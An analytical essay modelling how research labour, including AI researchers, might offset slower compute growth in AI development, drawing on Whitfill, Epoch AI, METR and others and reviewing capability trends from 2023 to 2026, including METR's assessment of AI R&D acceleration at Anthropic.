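If algorithmic progress depends fully on compute growth, effective compute slows by 43%, as much as physical compute. A thousandfold increase in effective compute then takes 4.5 years, compared with 2.6 before the slowdown and 3.4 if algorithms had kept their pace. A time horizon that had doubled every 6 months would double every 10 or 11 months. To keep capability on its old path, each order of magnitude of effective compute would have to add 76% more capability than before, compared with 34% more if algorithms had not slowed.

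Together, the shortage of experiments and the loss of gains from scale can slow algorithmic progress by at most 43%. If some of the 3× comes from experiments and the rest from larger runs, each part shrinks in proportion to compute, and so does the total.

A laboratory can put off part of the loss by moving chips from other uses to its largest run. In the earlier example of a laboratory whose total compute grows 2.5× a year, the largest run kept growing 5× a year for two years, while the rest of its compute grew 2.2× and then 1.9×. If compute for experiments grew at the same rate as the rest, and algorithmic progress depended on experiments alone, effective compute would grow 20% more slowly than before in the first year and 25% more slowly in the second. The slowdown would reach the full 43% in the third year, when the laboratory stopped raising the largest run's share.

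### How well the assumptions hold

Past trends are not enough to establish that compute drove algorithmic progress, because other things grew steadily at the same time. OpenAI's staff also grew rapidly, for example, and the time horizon could have followed the same trend even if better algorithms had come entirely from hiring. The causes are easier to separate when one growth rate changes and the others do not. METR (2026) reported in January that time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since it published the original trend. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, they would have grown only 2.4-fold.

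The time horizon was therefore growing about twice as fast as before on a logarithmic scale. If it were strictly proportional to compute, compute growth should also have doubled on that scale, but OpenAI's total compute grew about 4× in both 2024 and 2025. Something else must have helped, such as reasoning training or a rise in the capability gained per order of magnitude of compute. Epoch AI also points to a year when capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the likelier explanation. Compute growth alone is therefore a poor guide to capability gains over a year or so, though this does not prove that algorithms could keep up their pace if compute slowed.

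Leaving out research labour matters little if the only labour is human. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that including it reduces the loss from 50% to about 45% when compute growth halves. The more important question is whether a laboratory with many more researchers, human or AI, could do without some of the experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) addresses this by studying the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to salaries, the laboratories used more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu used the size of that shift to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if labour can readily replace compute and 0 if labour cannot replace compute at all.

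The answer depends on what counts as an experiment. If any research compute is useful, the elasticity is about 2.6, so labour can replace much of it. If researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, the elasticity is about zero. The data are too limited to show which is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute.

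Neither case fits the proportional model well. In the first, laboratories can make up for missing chips with more labour. In the second, only near-frontier experiments count, so extra researchers would be of no use without more experiments. But a slowdown that affected training and research equally would not reduce the number of experiments. A laboratory with 100 units of research compute whose largest training run uses 10 can run ten full-size experiments, and it can still run ten whether both amounts grow 5× or only 2.5×.

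The slope γ may also not be constant, and the levelling-off in Whitfill and colleagues' data suggests it might fall as compute rises. When they allowed for this, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. If each order of magnitude of compute instead brings more capability than the last, their main forecasts overstate the delays.

The model also leaves out the time algorithmic progress takes to adjust to slower compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues say that half the adjustment takes only months, because compute is growing so fast. In their equation, the half-life is roughly ln(2) / (λ × growth of E), with growth measured on a natural log scale. They do not give a value for λ. If it is 1, the half-life is about 5 months when experiment compute grows 5× a year and 9 months when it grows 2.5×. If λ is 0.5, both times double. One year into the slowdown of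 the worked example, algorithms would still be improving 2.1× to 2.4× a year, and that rate would still be falling toward 1.9×.

Adjustment takes longer after a more severe slowdown. If compute growth fell to 1.4× a year, the rate Nesov expected once spending stopped rising, the half-life would be two years with λ at 1 and four with λ at 0.5. Most of the effect on algorithmic progress could then take several years to appear. The equation may be unreliable in such a case, though. Ho and Whitfill point out that Jones designed it for economies that grow a few percent a year, not for inputs that multiply within months.

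The assumption most likely to fail is that AI does not speed up its own development. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in compute or human labour if each additional ECI point raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the increase per point has been 9% since coding agents appeared.

A feedback loop weaker than the threshold would speed up algorithmic progress, but that progress would still depend on compute. If compute grows more slowly, models improve more slowly, so their contribution to research also grows more slowly. If the loop's strength stayed constant and compute were the only outside input, capability growth would eventually become proportional to compute growth. But a strengthening loop could offset a compute slowdown, at least for a time, and Cunningham and colleagues see signs that the 9%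 has been rising. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of them wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

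## How research labour, human and AI, can offset slower compute growth

Finding better algorithms takes labour as well as experiments, because people or AI systems have to think of the ideas, write the code and interpret the results. The proportional model leaves out this labour and assumes that experiments alone produce better algorithms. A laboratory with more of it may be able to find better algorithms with fewer chips.

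### Adding labour to the model

In an appendix to their forecasts, Whitfill and colleagues replace experiment compute, E, with a combination of E and research labour, L:

**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ**

The expression in brackets is research effort. Economists call this way of combining inputs a Cobb-Douglas function. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour counts relative to experiments. If α is 0.5, quadrupling labour doubles research effort, and so does quadrupling experiments. Algorithmic progress then settles at this rate:

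**growth of A = (λ/β) × [(1 − α) × growth of E + α × growth of L]**

Suppose that in the worked example α is 0.5, labour doubles every year, and λ/β is 0.954, close to the estimate from OpenAI's growth. Experiments grow by 0.70 orders of magnitude a year and labour by 0.30, so the average is 0.50. Multiplying by 0.954 gives 0.48, so algorithms improve 3× a year, as before.

| Compute | Labour | Algorithms | Effective compute | Slowdown |
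|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 2× | 3× | 15× (1.18 OOMs) | – |
| 2.5× | 2× | 2.2× | 5.4× (0.73 OOMs) | 38% |
| 2.5× | 4× | 3× | 7.5× (0.88 OOMs) | 26% |
| 2.5× | 8× | 4.2× | 10× (1.02 OOMs) | 13% |
| 2.5× | 17× | 6× | 15× (1.18 OOMs) | none |

*Growth is per year, after algorithms have fully adjusted.*

If compute growth drops to 2.5× a year and labour keeps doubling, effective compute growth slows by 38%, only slightly less than the 43% in the compute-only model. At that rate of compute growth, labour must grow 4× a year to keep algorithms improving 3× a year, and about 17× a year to keep effective compute growing 15× a year.

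Labour would not have to grow as fast if it matters more to algorithmic progress. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated α at about 0.67 for OpenAI. With that value, and λ/β adjusted so that algorithmic progress still starts at 3× a year, labour would have to grow 2.8× a year to keep algorithms on their old path and about 7× a year to keep effective compute on its old path.

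### Where the labour could come from

Hiring might increase staff 4× a year for a year or two. Staff at the leading laboratories grew roughly 2–3× a year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues. Hiring is much less likely to sustain growth of 17× a year, because a laboratory with 1,000 researchers would need 17,000 after one year, about 290,000 after two and about 5 million after three.

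AI could in principle supply that many. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate the number by dividing the amount of text a laboratory's chips can generate by the amount needed to do one researcher's work. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low. It also assumes that AI as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's models, and includes chips that now serve customers.

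Going from 2,000 human researchers to 20 million AI ones would be a 10,000-fold increase, equal to a little over three years of growth at 17× a year. But a laboratory can make that jump only once. After that, the number of AI researchers grows only if the laboratory gets more chips or uses less compute to run each one. Tadepalli uses an estimate that the inference compute needed for a fixed score on a science test falls about 3.2× a year. If chips also grow 2.5× a year, the AI workforce grows 8× a year. That is more than enough to keep algorithms improving at their earlier pace, but too little to keep effective compute growing at its earlier pace unless the AI researchers also get better at their work.

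Use of AI labour is already growing very fast from a small base. Willison (2026) shows a chart from OpenAI in which the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day by late August, which would come to $150,000 over 250 working days. This does not mean that research output has risen in proportion, because coding is only part of research.

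### When experiments become a hard limit

The Cobb-Douglas function has an implausible feature: a laboratory can make up for any shortage of experiments by adding enough labour. A more general formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, allows for a limit:

**research effort = [(1 − α) × E^ρ + α × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)**

The elasticity of substitution is 1 / (1 − ρ). As ρ approaches 0, the elasticity approaches 1 and the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. If ρ is positive, labour can replace experiments entirely, but if ρ is negative, the scarcer input caps research effort no matter how much of the other is available.

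Suppose α is 0.5, and a laboratory repeatedly loses half its experiments but wants to keep its research effort constant. The table shows how much labour it needs, as a multiple of its starting labour.

| Experiments left | Elasticity 2.6 | Elasticity 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | Elasticity 0.83 | Elasticity 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.6× | 2× | 2.2× | 2.6× |
| 1/4 | 2.1× | 4× | 6.9× | 29× |
| 1/8 | 2.4× | 8× | 38× | impossible |
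| 1/16 | 2.7× | 16× | 860× | impossible |
| 1/32 | 2.8× | 32× | impossible | impossible |

The four columns hardly differ after the first halving, so we could not use data from a period of modest changes to tell which one is right. After three halvings, the lowest requirement is 2.4 times the labour, and in at least one column no amount of labour is enough.

The ceiling matters less for human labour than for AI labour. In the worked example, experiment compute grows 2.5× a year even after the slowdown, while staff grows 2×. Compute per researcher therefore keeps rising, which moves the laboratory away from the point where experiments are the scarce input. It would approach the ceiling only if labour grew much faster than compute, which might happen once AI does the research.

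### The debate over compute bottlenecks

The elasticity of 2.6 in the table is Whitfill and Wu's estimate for raw compute. If researchers' wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, laboratories buy ten times as much compute per employee at an elasticity of 1, and almost 400 times as much at an elasticity of 2.6.

Their other estimate is about zero and applies to experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Chips became much cheaper, but models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Even so, laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as we would expect if they could not do without such experiments.

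Researchers can learn from smaller runs, which Whitfill and Wu account for with a multiplier. If a run a thousandth of the full size is just as informative, a laboratory can do a thousand times as many. But a constant multiplier does not remove the bottleneck, because the small runs must still grow along with the large ones. To remove it, laboratories would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small runs, so that experiments could stay the same size while models grew. AI researchers might help with this, which is one reason Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed.

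Tom Davidson tried out a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). He found that if ρ is −0.2, which means an elasticity of substitution of 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would speed up algorithmic progress only about 30-fold. Epoch AI had argued that a limit of this kind would end any acceleration driven by software alone, but noted that nobody had a good estimate of how strong the limit was.

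One critic replied that history rules out such a low elasticity. Since AlexNet in 2012, compute for experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude, and research labour by three or four. If neither could readily replace the other, labour would now be a severe bottleneck and extra chips would add almost nothing to progress.

This argument needs care because compute has also become cheaper relative to labour by orders of magnitude. When that happens, laboratories will buy more chips per researcher even if chips are a poor substitute for researchers. How laboratories divide their spending is better evidence because it reflects both prices and quantities. With an elasticity of 0.83, a 30,000-fold rise in compute per researcher would have cut compute's share of research spending from a half to about a ninth. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up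 only about a third of the cost of developing a model, and computing makes up most of the rest.

Davidson found the objection convincing for raw compute and concluded that the elasticity was probably above 0.83. He found it less convincing if the input is the number of near-frontier experiments. That number has not grown by orders of magnitude, and may have fallen slightly as training runs have grown. Laboratories have to spend more and more on chips to keep the number steady, which fits their actual spending.

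The critic also proposed a thought experiment about a company that has OpenAI's chips, but whose researchers think ten times more slowly and are at best as good as OpenAI's median employee. Its progress would surely be much slower, perhaps ten times slower. It would be a strange coincidence if extra thinking helped a lot up to the level of OpenAI's current staff and hardly at all beyond it. Davidson agreed that this was probably the strongest argument against a hard limit. A defender of the limit would have to say that the slow researchers had no use for more chips, but they could surely use them to run automated searches through possible designs.

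At present neither labour nor compute seems to be a hard limit, since laboratories pay top researchers very high salaries and researchers still ask for more chips. This is good evidence that doubling or quadrupling labour would help, but weak evidence about the effect of a thousandfold increase, which a laboratory could reach by automating research.

To get better data, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare their progress. Using AI agents as the extra labour would make the test cheaper. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

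### Coding labour and research taste

The AI Futures Project used interviews and surveys to estimate how much each input contributes at present:

- Ten times the experiment compute multiplies research effort by about 2.5.
- A hundred times the parallel coding labour multiplies it by about 2.
- Coding labour alone can multiply it by at most 15, however much a laboratory adds.

Halving a laboratory's experiments would then cut its research effort by about 24%. The laboratory would need about six times as many coders to make up the loss, compared with twice as much labour in the worked example. Other kinds of research labour probably help more than coding, and the group's rough allowance for them lowers the multiple from six to about three. The group attributes around 70% of the recent growth in research effort to experiment compute.

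The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) treats coding separately from research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. Extra coders help a laboratory carry out experiments faster, but only until it runs short of chips. Better taste helps the laboratory make more progress with each experiment it runs.

In the formulas above, better taste acts like a larger E. If each experiment becomes twice as valuable, half as many experiments produce the same progress, even if the elasticity of substitution is zero. In the worked example, a laboratory whose experiments grow 2.5× a year could keep algorithmic progress on its old path by doubling the value of its average experiment every year.

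More researchers may be a poor substitute for better research taste. Tadepalli points out that standard growth models treat enough weak researchers as equal to any strong one. Few people in the field would believe the implication that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Whether AI will acquire such taste quickly is unclear, but there are signs of progress. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with human researchers' decisions, Claude Mythos Preview's were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. However, choosing the next step is easier than choosing a research programme, and taste probably also depends on learning which ideas worked, which requires experiments. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that many of the values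 in its model are intuitive guesses.

### When the software feedback loop sustains itself

Suppose AI does all the research and the laboratory's stock of chips is fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for L in the Cobb-Douglas version gives

**growth of A ∝ A^(αλ − β)**

Progress speeds up as A rises if **α × (λ/β) > 1**. Below that threshold, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce, and progress slows. In the worked example, the product is 0.48, so the loop cannot sustain itself.

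Whitfill and Wu derive the condition for each type of substitution:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition with a fixed stock of chips |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ/β > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | α × (λ/β) > 1 |
| Below 1 | ideas must get easier to find as algorithms improve |

They consider the last condition fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could already produce accelerating progress. But even with an elasticity below 1, progress could be very fast for a while before the shortage of experiments stopped it from accelerating.

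Chan and colleagues use the most favourable case, in which experiments do not limit progress. They cite Ho and Whitfill's estimates of λ/β, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research, although the uncertainty ranges for two of the three extend below 1. With the average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, each doubling of A takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about a year and a half.

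The result depends heavily on leaving experiments out. The estimates attribute all past progress to researchers, but experiment compute was also growing. If labour accounts for only a share α of that progress, the averages pass the threshold only when α is above 0.72. With the 0.67 estimated for OpenAI, the product of α and the average is 0.93, just below the threshold. Chan and colleagues warn that λ/β would be lower in a period of slow compute growth than in the past. A compute slowdown could therefore weaken the feedback loop that might offset it.

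Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* also simulates a world where AI has automated AI research and the amount of compute for experiments stays constant. It assumes that half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from more compute, and simulates only the software half.

Tadepalli's model has two conditions. The compute needed to run AI must keep falling, because a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. AI must also keep taking over new research tasks, or the ones left to humans will become a bottleneck. Tadepalli measures both as returns to research, and a value above 1 is enough to meet each condition. The estimates are 1.07 for reducing the compute needed to run AI (range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for taking over tasks (range 0.60 to 8.22). The second estimate is high because AI's time horizon has grown quickly, and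 each doubling of that horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before.

Both values exceeded 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The model omits experiments and its inputs are very uncertain, so this figure is not the probability that the loop will sustain itself. The simulations do suggest that running costs are the more likely weak point.

### What METR's 2026 work adds

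METR's researchers and their co-authors avoid having to know exactly how labour and experiments combine. Cunningham and colleagues split the loop into three links and multiply them:

**(return to research) × (research effort per unit of capability) × (capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1**

They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about 3× a year. For the last link, they equate a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency with 6.5 ECI points. The loop sustains itself if those 6.5 points also raise research effort about 2.7-fold, so the threshold is an increase of roughly 15% per point.

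Their estimate of 9% per point to date assumes that Claude made Anthropic's engineers four times as productive, as the engineers reported, while the best Claude models gained 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. If the gain were only twofold, near the lower bound that a METR researcher derived from Anthropic's coding data, the estimate would be about 4% per point. Cunningham and colleagues are least certain about the link between model capability and research speed.

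Their framework also shows how a loop could start and then stall. Suppose training consists of two processes that each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Similarly, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. A few months of rapid gains in such areas would therefore be poor evidence that algorithms could offset a long compute slowdown.

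### How labour can amplify a slowdown

The estimates so far assume that labour keeps growing at the same rate when compute slows. But laboratories pay researchers and buy chips with the same money, and Whitfill and colleagues note that one investment process plausibly drives both. If labour growth slows in proportion to compute growth, from 2× a year to about 1.5×, growth in effective compute slows by 43%, as much as growth in compute itself, and labour offsets nothing. If hiring stops, growth in effective compute slows by 50%, more than growth in compute.

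AI labour depends on chips even more directly. In the Cobb-Douglas example, halving the chips of a laboratory with a fixed human staff reduces its research effort by 29%, because only the experiments are halved. If AI does all the research labour and shares those chips with the experiments, halving the chips halves both inputs, and research effort falls by 50%.

Laboratories already have to divide their research compute between coding agents and experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If that share keeps rising, the trade-off will become more serious.

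The feedback loop increases the dependence on chips further. Suppose AI does all the research in the worked example, and the number of AI researchers grows with both chips and algorithmic efficiency. The growth of A then settles at

**(λ/β) / (1 − α × λ/β) × growth of compute**

or about 1.8 times the growth of compute.

| Who does the research | Effective compute when chips grow 5× | When chips grow 2.5× | Loss per year |
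|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, with staff doubling every year | 15× | 5.4× | 0.44 OOMs |
| AI | 94× | 13× | 0.85 OOMs |

*Illustrative rates of annual growth, after algorithms have fully adjusted.*

Automated research almost makes up for the slowdown, since 13× is close to the original 15×. Yet the slowdown reduces progress about twice as much in the automated laboratory as in the human one. The first comparison is with the past, and the second is with what AI researchers could have done with more chips. The figures assume that models become more efficient to run as fast as they become more efficient to train, and that Cobb-Douglas still holds when AI labour is abundant. If experiments became a hard limit, both results for AI would be lower.

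Cunningham and colleagues also describe a financial loop, in which better models bring in revenue or investment that pays for more chips and data, and these produce better models. When compute growth slows, this loop weakens, and the laboratory may have less to spend on chips and staff in later years.

How much labour can help depends on why compute growth slows. If chip factories or power plants cannot keep up, a laboratory still has money to spend on researchers. If investors lose confidence, it may have to cut both chip orders and hiring.

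## Compute and capability growth from 2023 to 2026

No leading laboratory has yet had to offset a lasting slowdown in compute growth, so nobody knows how well extra research labour would do it. The past four years do show, however, that the pace of capability gains can change while training compute keeps growing at its usual rate. This happened across the industry in 2024, and it has probably happened again at Anthropic since October 2025.

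### The acceleration of 2024

For its latest estimate, based on data from September 2026, Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to record ECI scores. One line covers ten non-reasoning models, each the best of its kind when released, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and rises 6 points a year. The other covers 13 record-setting reasoning models from September 2024 onwards and rises 14 points a year. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the reasoning line was at about 137 and the non-reasoning line at just under 133, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

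An earlier Epoch AI analysis, with data up to December 2025, fitted two connected lines to 17 record-setting models without separating them by type. Of 5,000 possible dates for the bend between the lines, April 8, 2024, fitted best. Progress rose from about 8 points a year before the bend to about 15 after it, with a 90% range of 1.3× to 3.1× for the speed-up. Epoch AI also resampled the data 2,000 times and compared the bent line with a straight one, penalizing the bent line for its extra flexibility. The bent line did better in 80% or 90% of the samples, depending on the penalty, so there is a small chance that the bend is an accident of the data.

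Epoch AI links the change in April 2024 to reasoning models, but the first of them came out five months later, in September. The method may explain the mismatch, because it fits two lines that have to meet and so cannot show a sudden step. A step in September would pull the best-fitting bend to an earlier date.

The two analyses also give different figures for the old rate, mostly because they start at different times. The 6-point estimate begins with GPT-4, which hardly any model beat for a year. The 8-point estimate begins in December 2021 and includes the rapid gains that led to GPT-4. Starting with the flat year after GPT-4 makes the measured acceleration larger.

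Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied a stricter test to four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, the researchers compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. They fitted each curve to the early data, checked its forecasts for the following six months, then added the next AI model to the data and repeated the process. Checking forecasts guards against finding a false change in the trend, because a very flexible curve can match past data closely and still forecast badly.

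On the first three measures, the best forecasts came from separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best, with no sign of acceleration. Models taking that test get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and laboratories have not focused training on such conditions. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

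The three measures that accelerated largely cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a program can check the answers. The evidence for a general acceleration is weaker. Revenue is one rough check, since customers pay for many kinds of work. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8× in early 2026. But most of this increase in the growth rate comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic's revenue has grown about 10× a year and OpenAI's 3–4×, so combined growth would speed up even if each company kept growing at the same rate.

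*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* does not settle whether progress is still speeding up. A model with two straight lines represents a single change of methods, after which progress is faster but steady. Several curves that keep bending upwards forecast almost as well, and they would be consistent with a feedback loop in which AI improves AI.

Estimates of the change in the time horizon vary more. Epoch AI applied its connected-line method to METR's data and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, put the recent doubling time at 3.5 months, half the original seven. Single measurements are too uncertain to resolve the disagreement. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, was 4.8 hours, with an interval of 1.8 to 20 hours. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, twice that of a model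 released two months earlier, contributed heavily to the impression that progress was accelerating.

### Training compute over the same period

The compute used in the largest training runs kept growing 5× a year, while worldwide chip sales grew more slowly after 2023 than before. But the largest runs did not usually produce the most capable models, so the compute used for individual models is also relevant.

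| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 130 | 19 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 140 | 27 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | 137 minutes |

*Compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates, and some could be wrong by a factor of three.*

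GPT-5 used about three times as much compute as GPT-4 and scored 24 points higher. At roughly 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, the extra compute accounts for 7 or 8 of those points. Epoch AI puts GPT-5's compute between 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Even the upper figure, nearly ten times GPT-4's compute, would account for only about 15 points. Grok 4 used several times as much compute as GPT-5 but scored lower.

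Growth in the compute behind these models also sped up, from only about 1.2× a year between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 2.2× a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The ECI rose 3 points a year over the first interval and almost 18 points a year over the second. At 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, the faster compute growth accounts for about 4 of the extra 15 points a year. So slow compute growth probably explains part of the flat period after GPT-4, but faster growth probably doesn't explain most of the acceleration that followed.

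DeepSeek-R1 scored much higher than GPT-4 with a fifth of the compute. This result looks even more striking, but it is weaker evidence because the model's Chinese developer was following an approach that American laboratories had already developed.

The capability gains still involved more compute of some kind, because reasoning models use more inference compute for each question. Epoch AI notes that longer thinking, more reinforcement learning and the first reasoning models arrived within a few months of each other, which makes their effects hard to separate. A shortage of chips for running models could have prevented much of the gain.

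OpenAI also probably used less training compute on GPT-5 than on its previous flagship model, GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI argued in 2025, yet GPT-5 scored 12 points higher just over five months later. GPT-4.5 was a large pretraining run without reasoning training. GPT-5 had reasoning training, which at the time brought large gains for little extra compute, as o1 had shown.

A laboratory cannot keep improving its models this way for long. While reasoning training is a small part of a training run, a laboratory can multiply it by ten and add little to the total compute. Once it takes as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the whole run more than five times as large. OpenAI's total research compute also grew in 2025, and some of it went into the experiments behind GPT-5. GPT-5 therefore shows that a smaller final run can produce a better model, but it provides little evidence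 about what happens when a laboratory's total compute stops growing.

### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, is harder to interpret because Anthropic has not said how much compute it took. Anthropic fitted a line to the AECI scores of its earlier models, which had risen by about 13.6 points a year, and found Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of the trend.

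Ryan Greenblatt guessed from Anthropic's overall supply of chips that the company had trained Mythos Preview with around 10^27 FLOP. In that case, much of the jump in capability might have come from scale. The model's price supports this idea, since it cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous best model. Todd lists an unusually large training run as one possible explanation for the jump, along with chance and Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

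Even 10^27 FLOP would not have been above the industry's trend. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, and growth of 5× a year would bring that to 1.7 × 10^27 by April 2026. A training run of that size could still have been a very big step for Anthropic, which trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP.

Anthropic attributed the jump to research advances. It interviewed the people who had made them and concluded that they had done so without much help from AI, but said it could not publish the details. But the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, came out a little later in April and scored only 1 point above the old line, well within the margin of error. If better methods were the main cause of the jump, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too, unless its training began before the methods were ready. Model size probably mattered, though one pair of models is not enough to be sure.

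Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, doubts that there was much of a jump. METR's estimate of at least 16 hours applied only to software tasks at a 50% success rate, and requiring 80% success gave much shorter times. On the ECI, which covers more subjects, Mythos was not far from the existing trend. He also thinks much of the recent improvement came from tools such as code interpreters rather than from larger models. If so, the tools are an example of capability rising without more training compute.

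### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders normally cannot separate these causes because they do not know what happens inside an AI lab. Anthropic let METR examine its internal records, and METR published the results on November 5, 2026, as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free access to their models.

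METR's researchers worked for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They examined benchmark scores of unreleased models, training compute, measures of algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and the amount of code written. They interviewed about 15 people and often met with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring how much AI speeds up the company's work. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

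METR initially expected no large acceleration. It reasoned that research has diminishing returns and that progress depends on growing compute, so a much faster pace would need an unusual increase in some other input. The proportional model rests on a similar argument. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15× to 1.3× in 2026.

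Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as it had in the previous two. Considering all the evidence, most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

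METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of it, about 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that is right, Anthropic would now be progressing at 1.2 times its old speed without AI, and is progressing at twice its old speed with it. The 80% is a guess about October 2026. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, which fits Anthropic's account of how it developed Mythos Preview.

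Human researchers still direct the work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

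A rise of 1.9× would be remarkable if it came from better algorithms alone. Suppose Anthropic's training compute grew 5× a year throughout, algorithms had been improving 3× a year, and each order of magnitude of effective compute still brought as much capability as before. Algorithms would now have to be improving about 35× a year. That is more than three times as fast on a logarithmic scale, and AI assistants would have had to cause this speedup within a year. Some of the rise therefore probably has another source. Each order of magnitude may now bring more capability, or Anthropic's training may now more closely match the kinds of tasks the AECI measures.

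### Reasons for doubt about the doubling

The acceleration is clear only when METR includes non-public models. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Without the newest models, Anthropic's own estimate had been 1.7×. thezvi notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a one-time jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

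On Epoch AI's public scores, Anthropic's best model gained about 20 points in the 19 months from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, or 13 points a year. It gained almost 16 more in the eight months to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or 22 a year. That is a speed-up of roughly 1.7×, but the estimate depends on three scores that could each be off by several points. At least 3 of the 16 points only brought Anthropic level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was already ahead at the start of those eight months. The highest score from any company rose at close to its usual rate over the same period.

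Because catching up is easier than leading, an acceleration at one company that was behind its rivals need not mean that the frontier is moving faster. Later results make this less of a concern. Based on Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models, the expected record for mid-November 2026 was 168, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released that month, scored 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. One score at the top of the range does not establish a new trend, but it is what one would expect if the internal acceleration had begun to reach public models.

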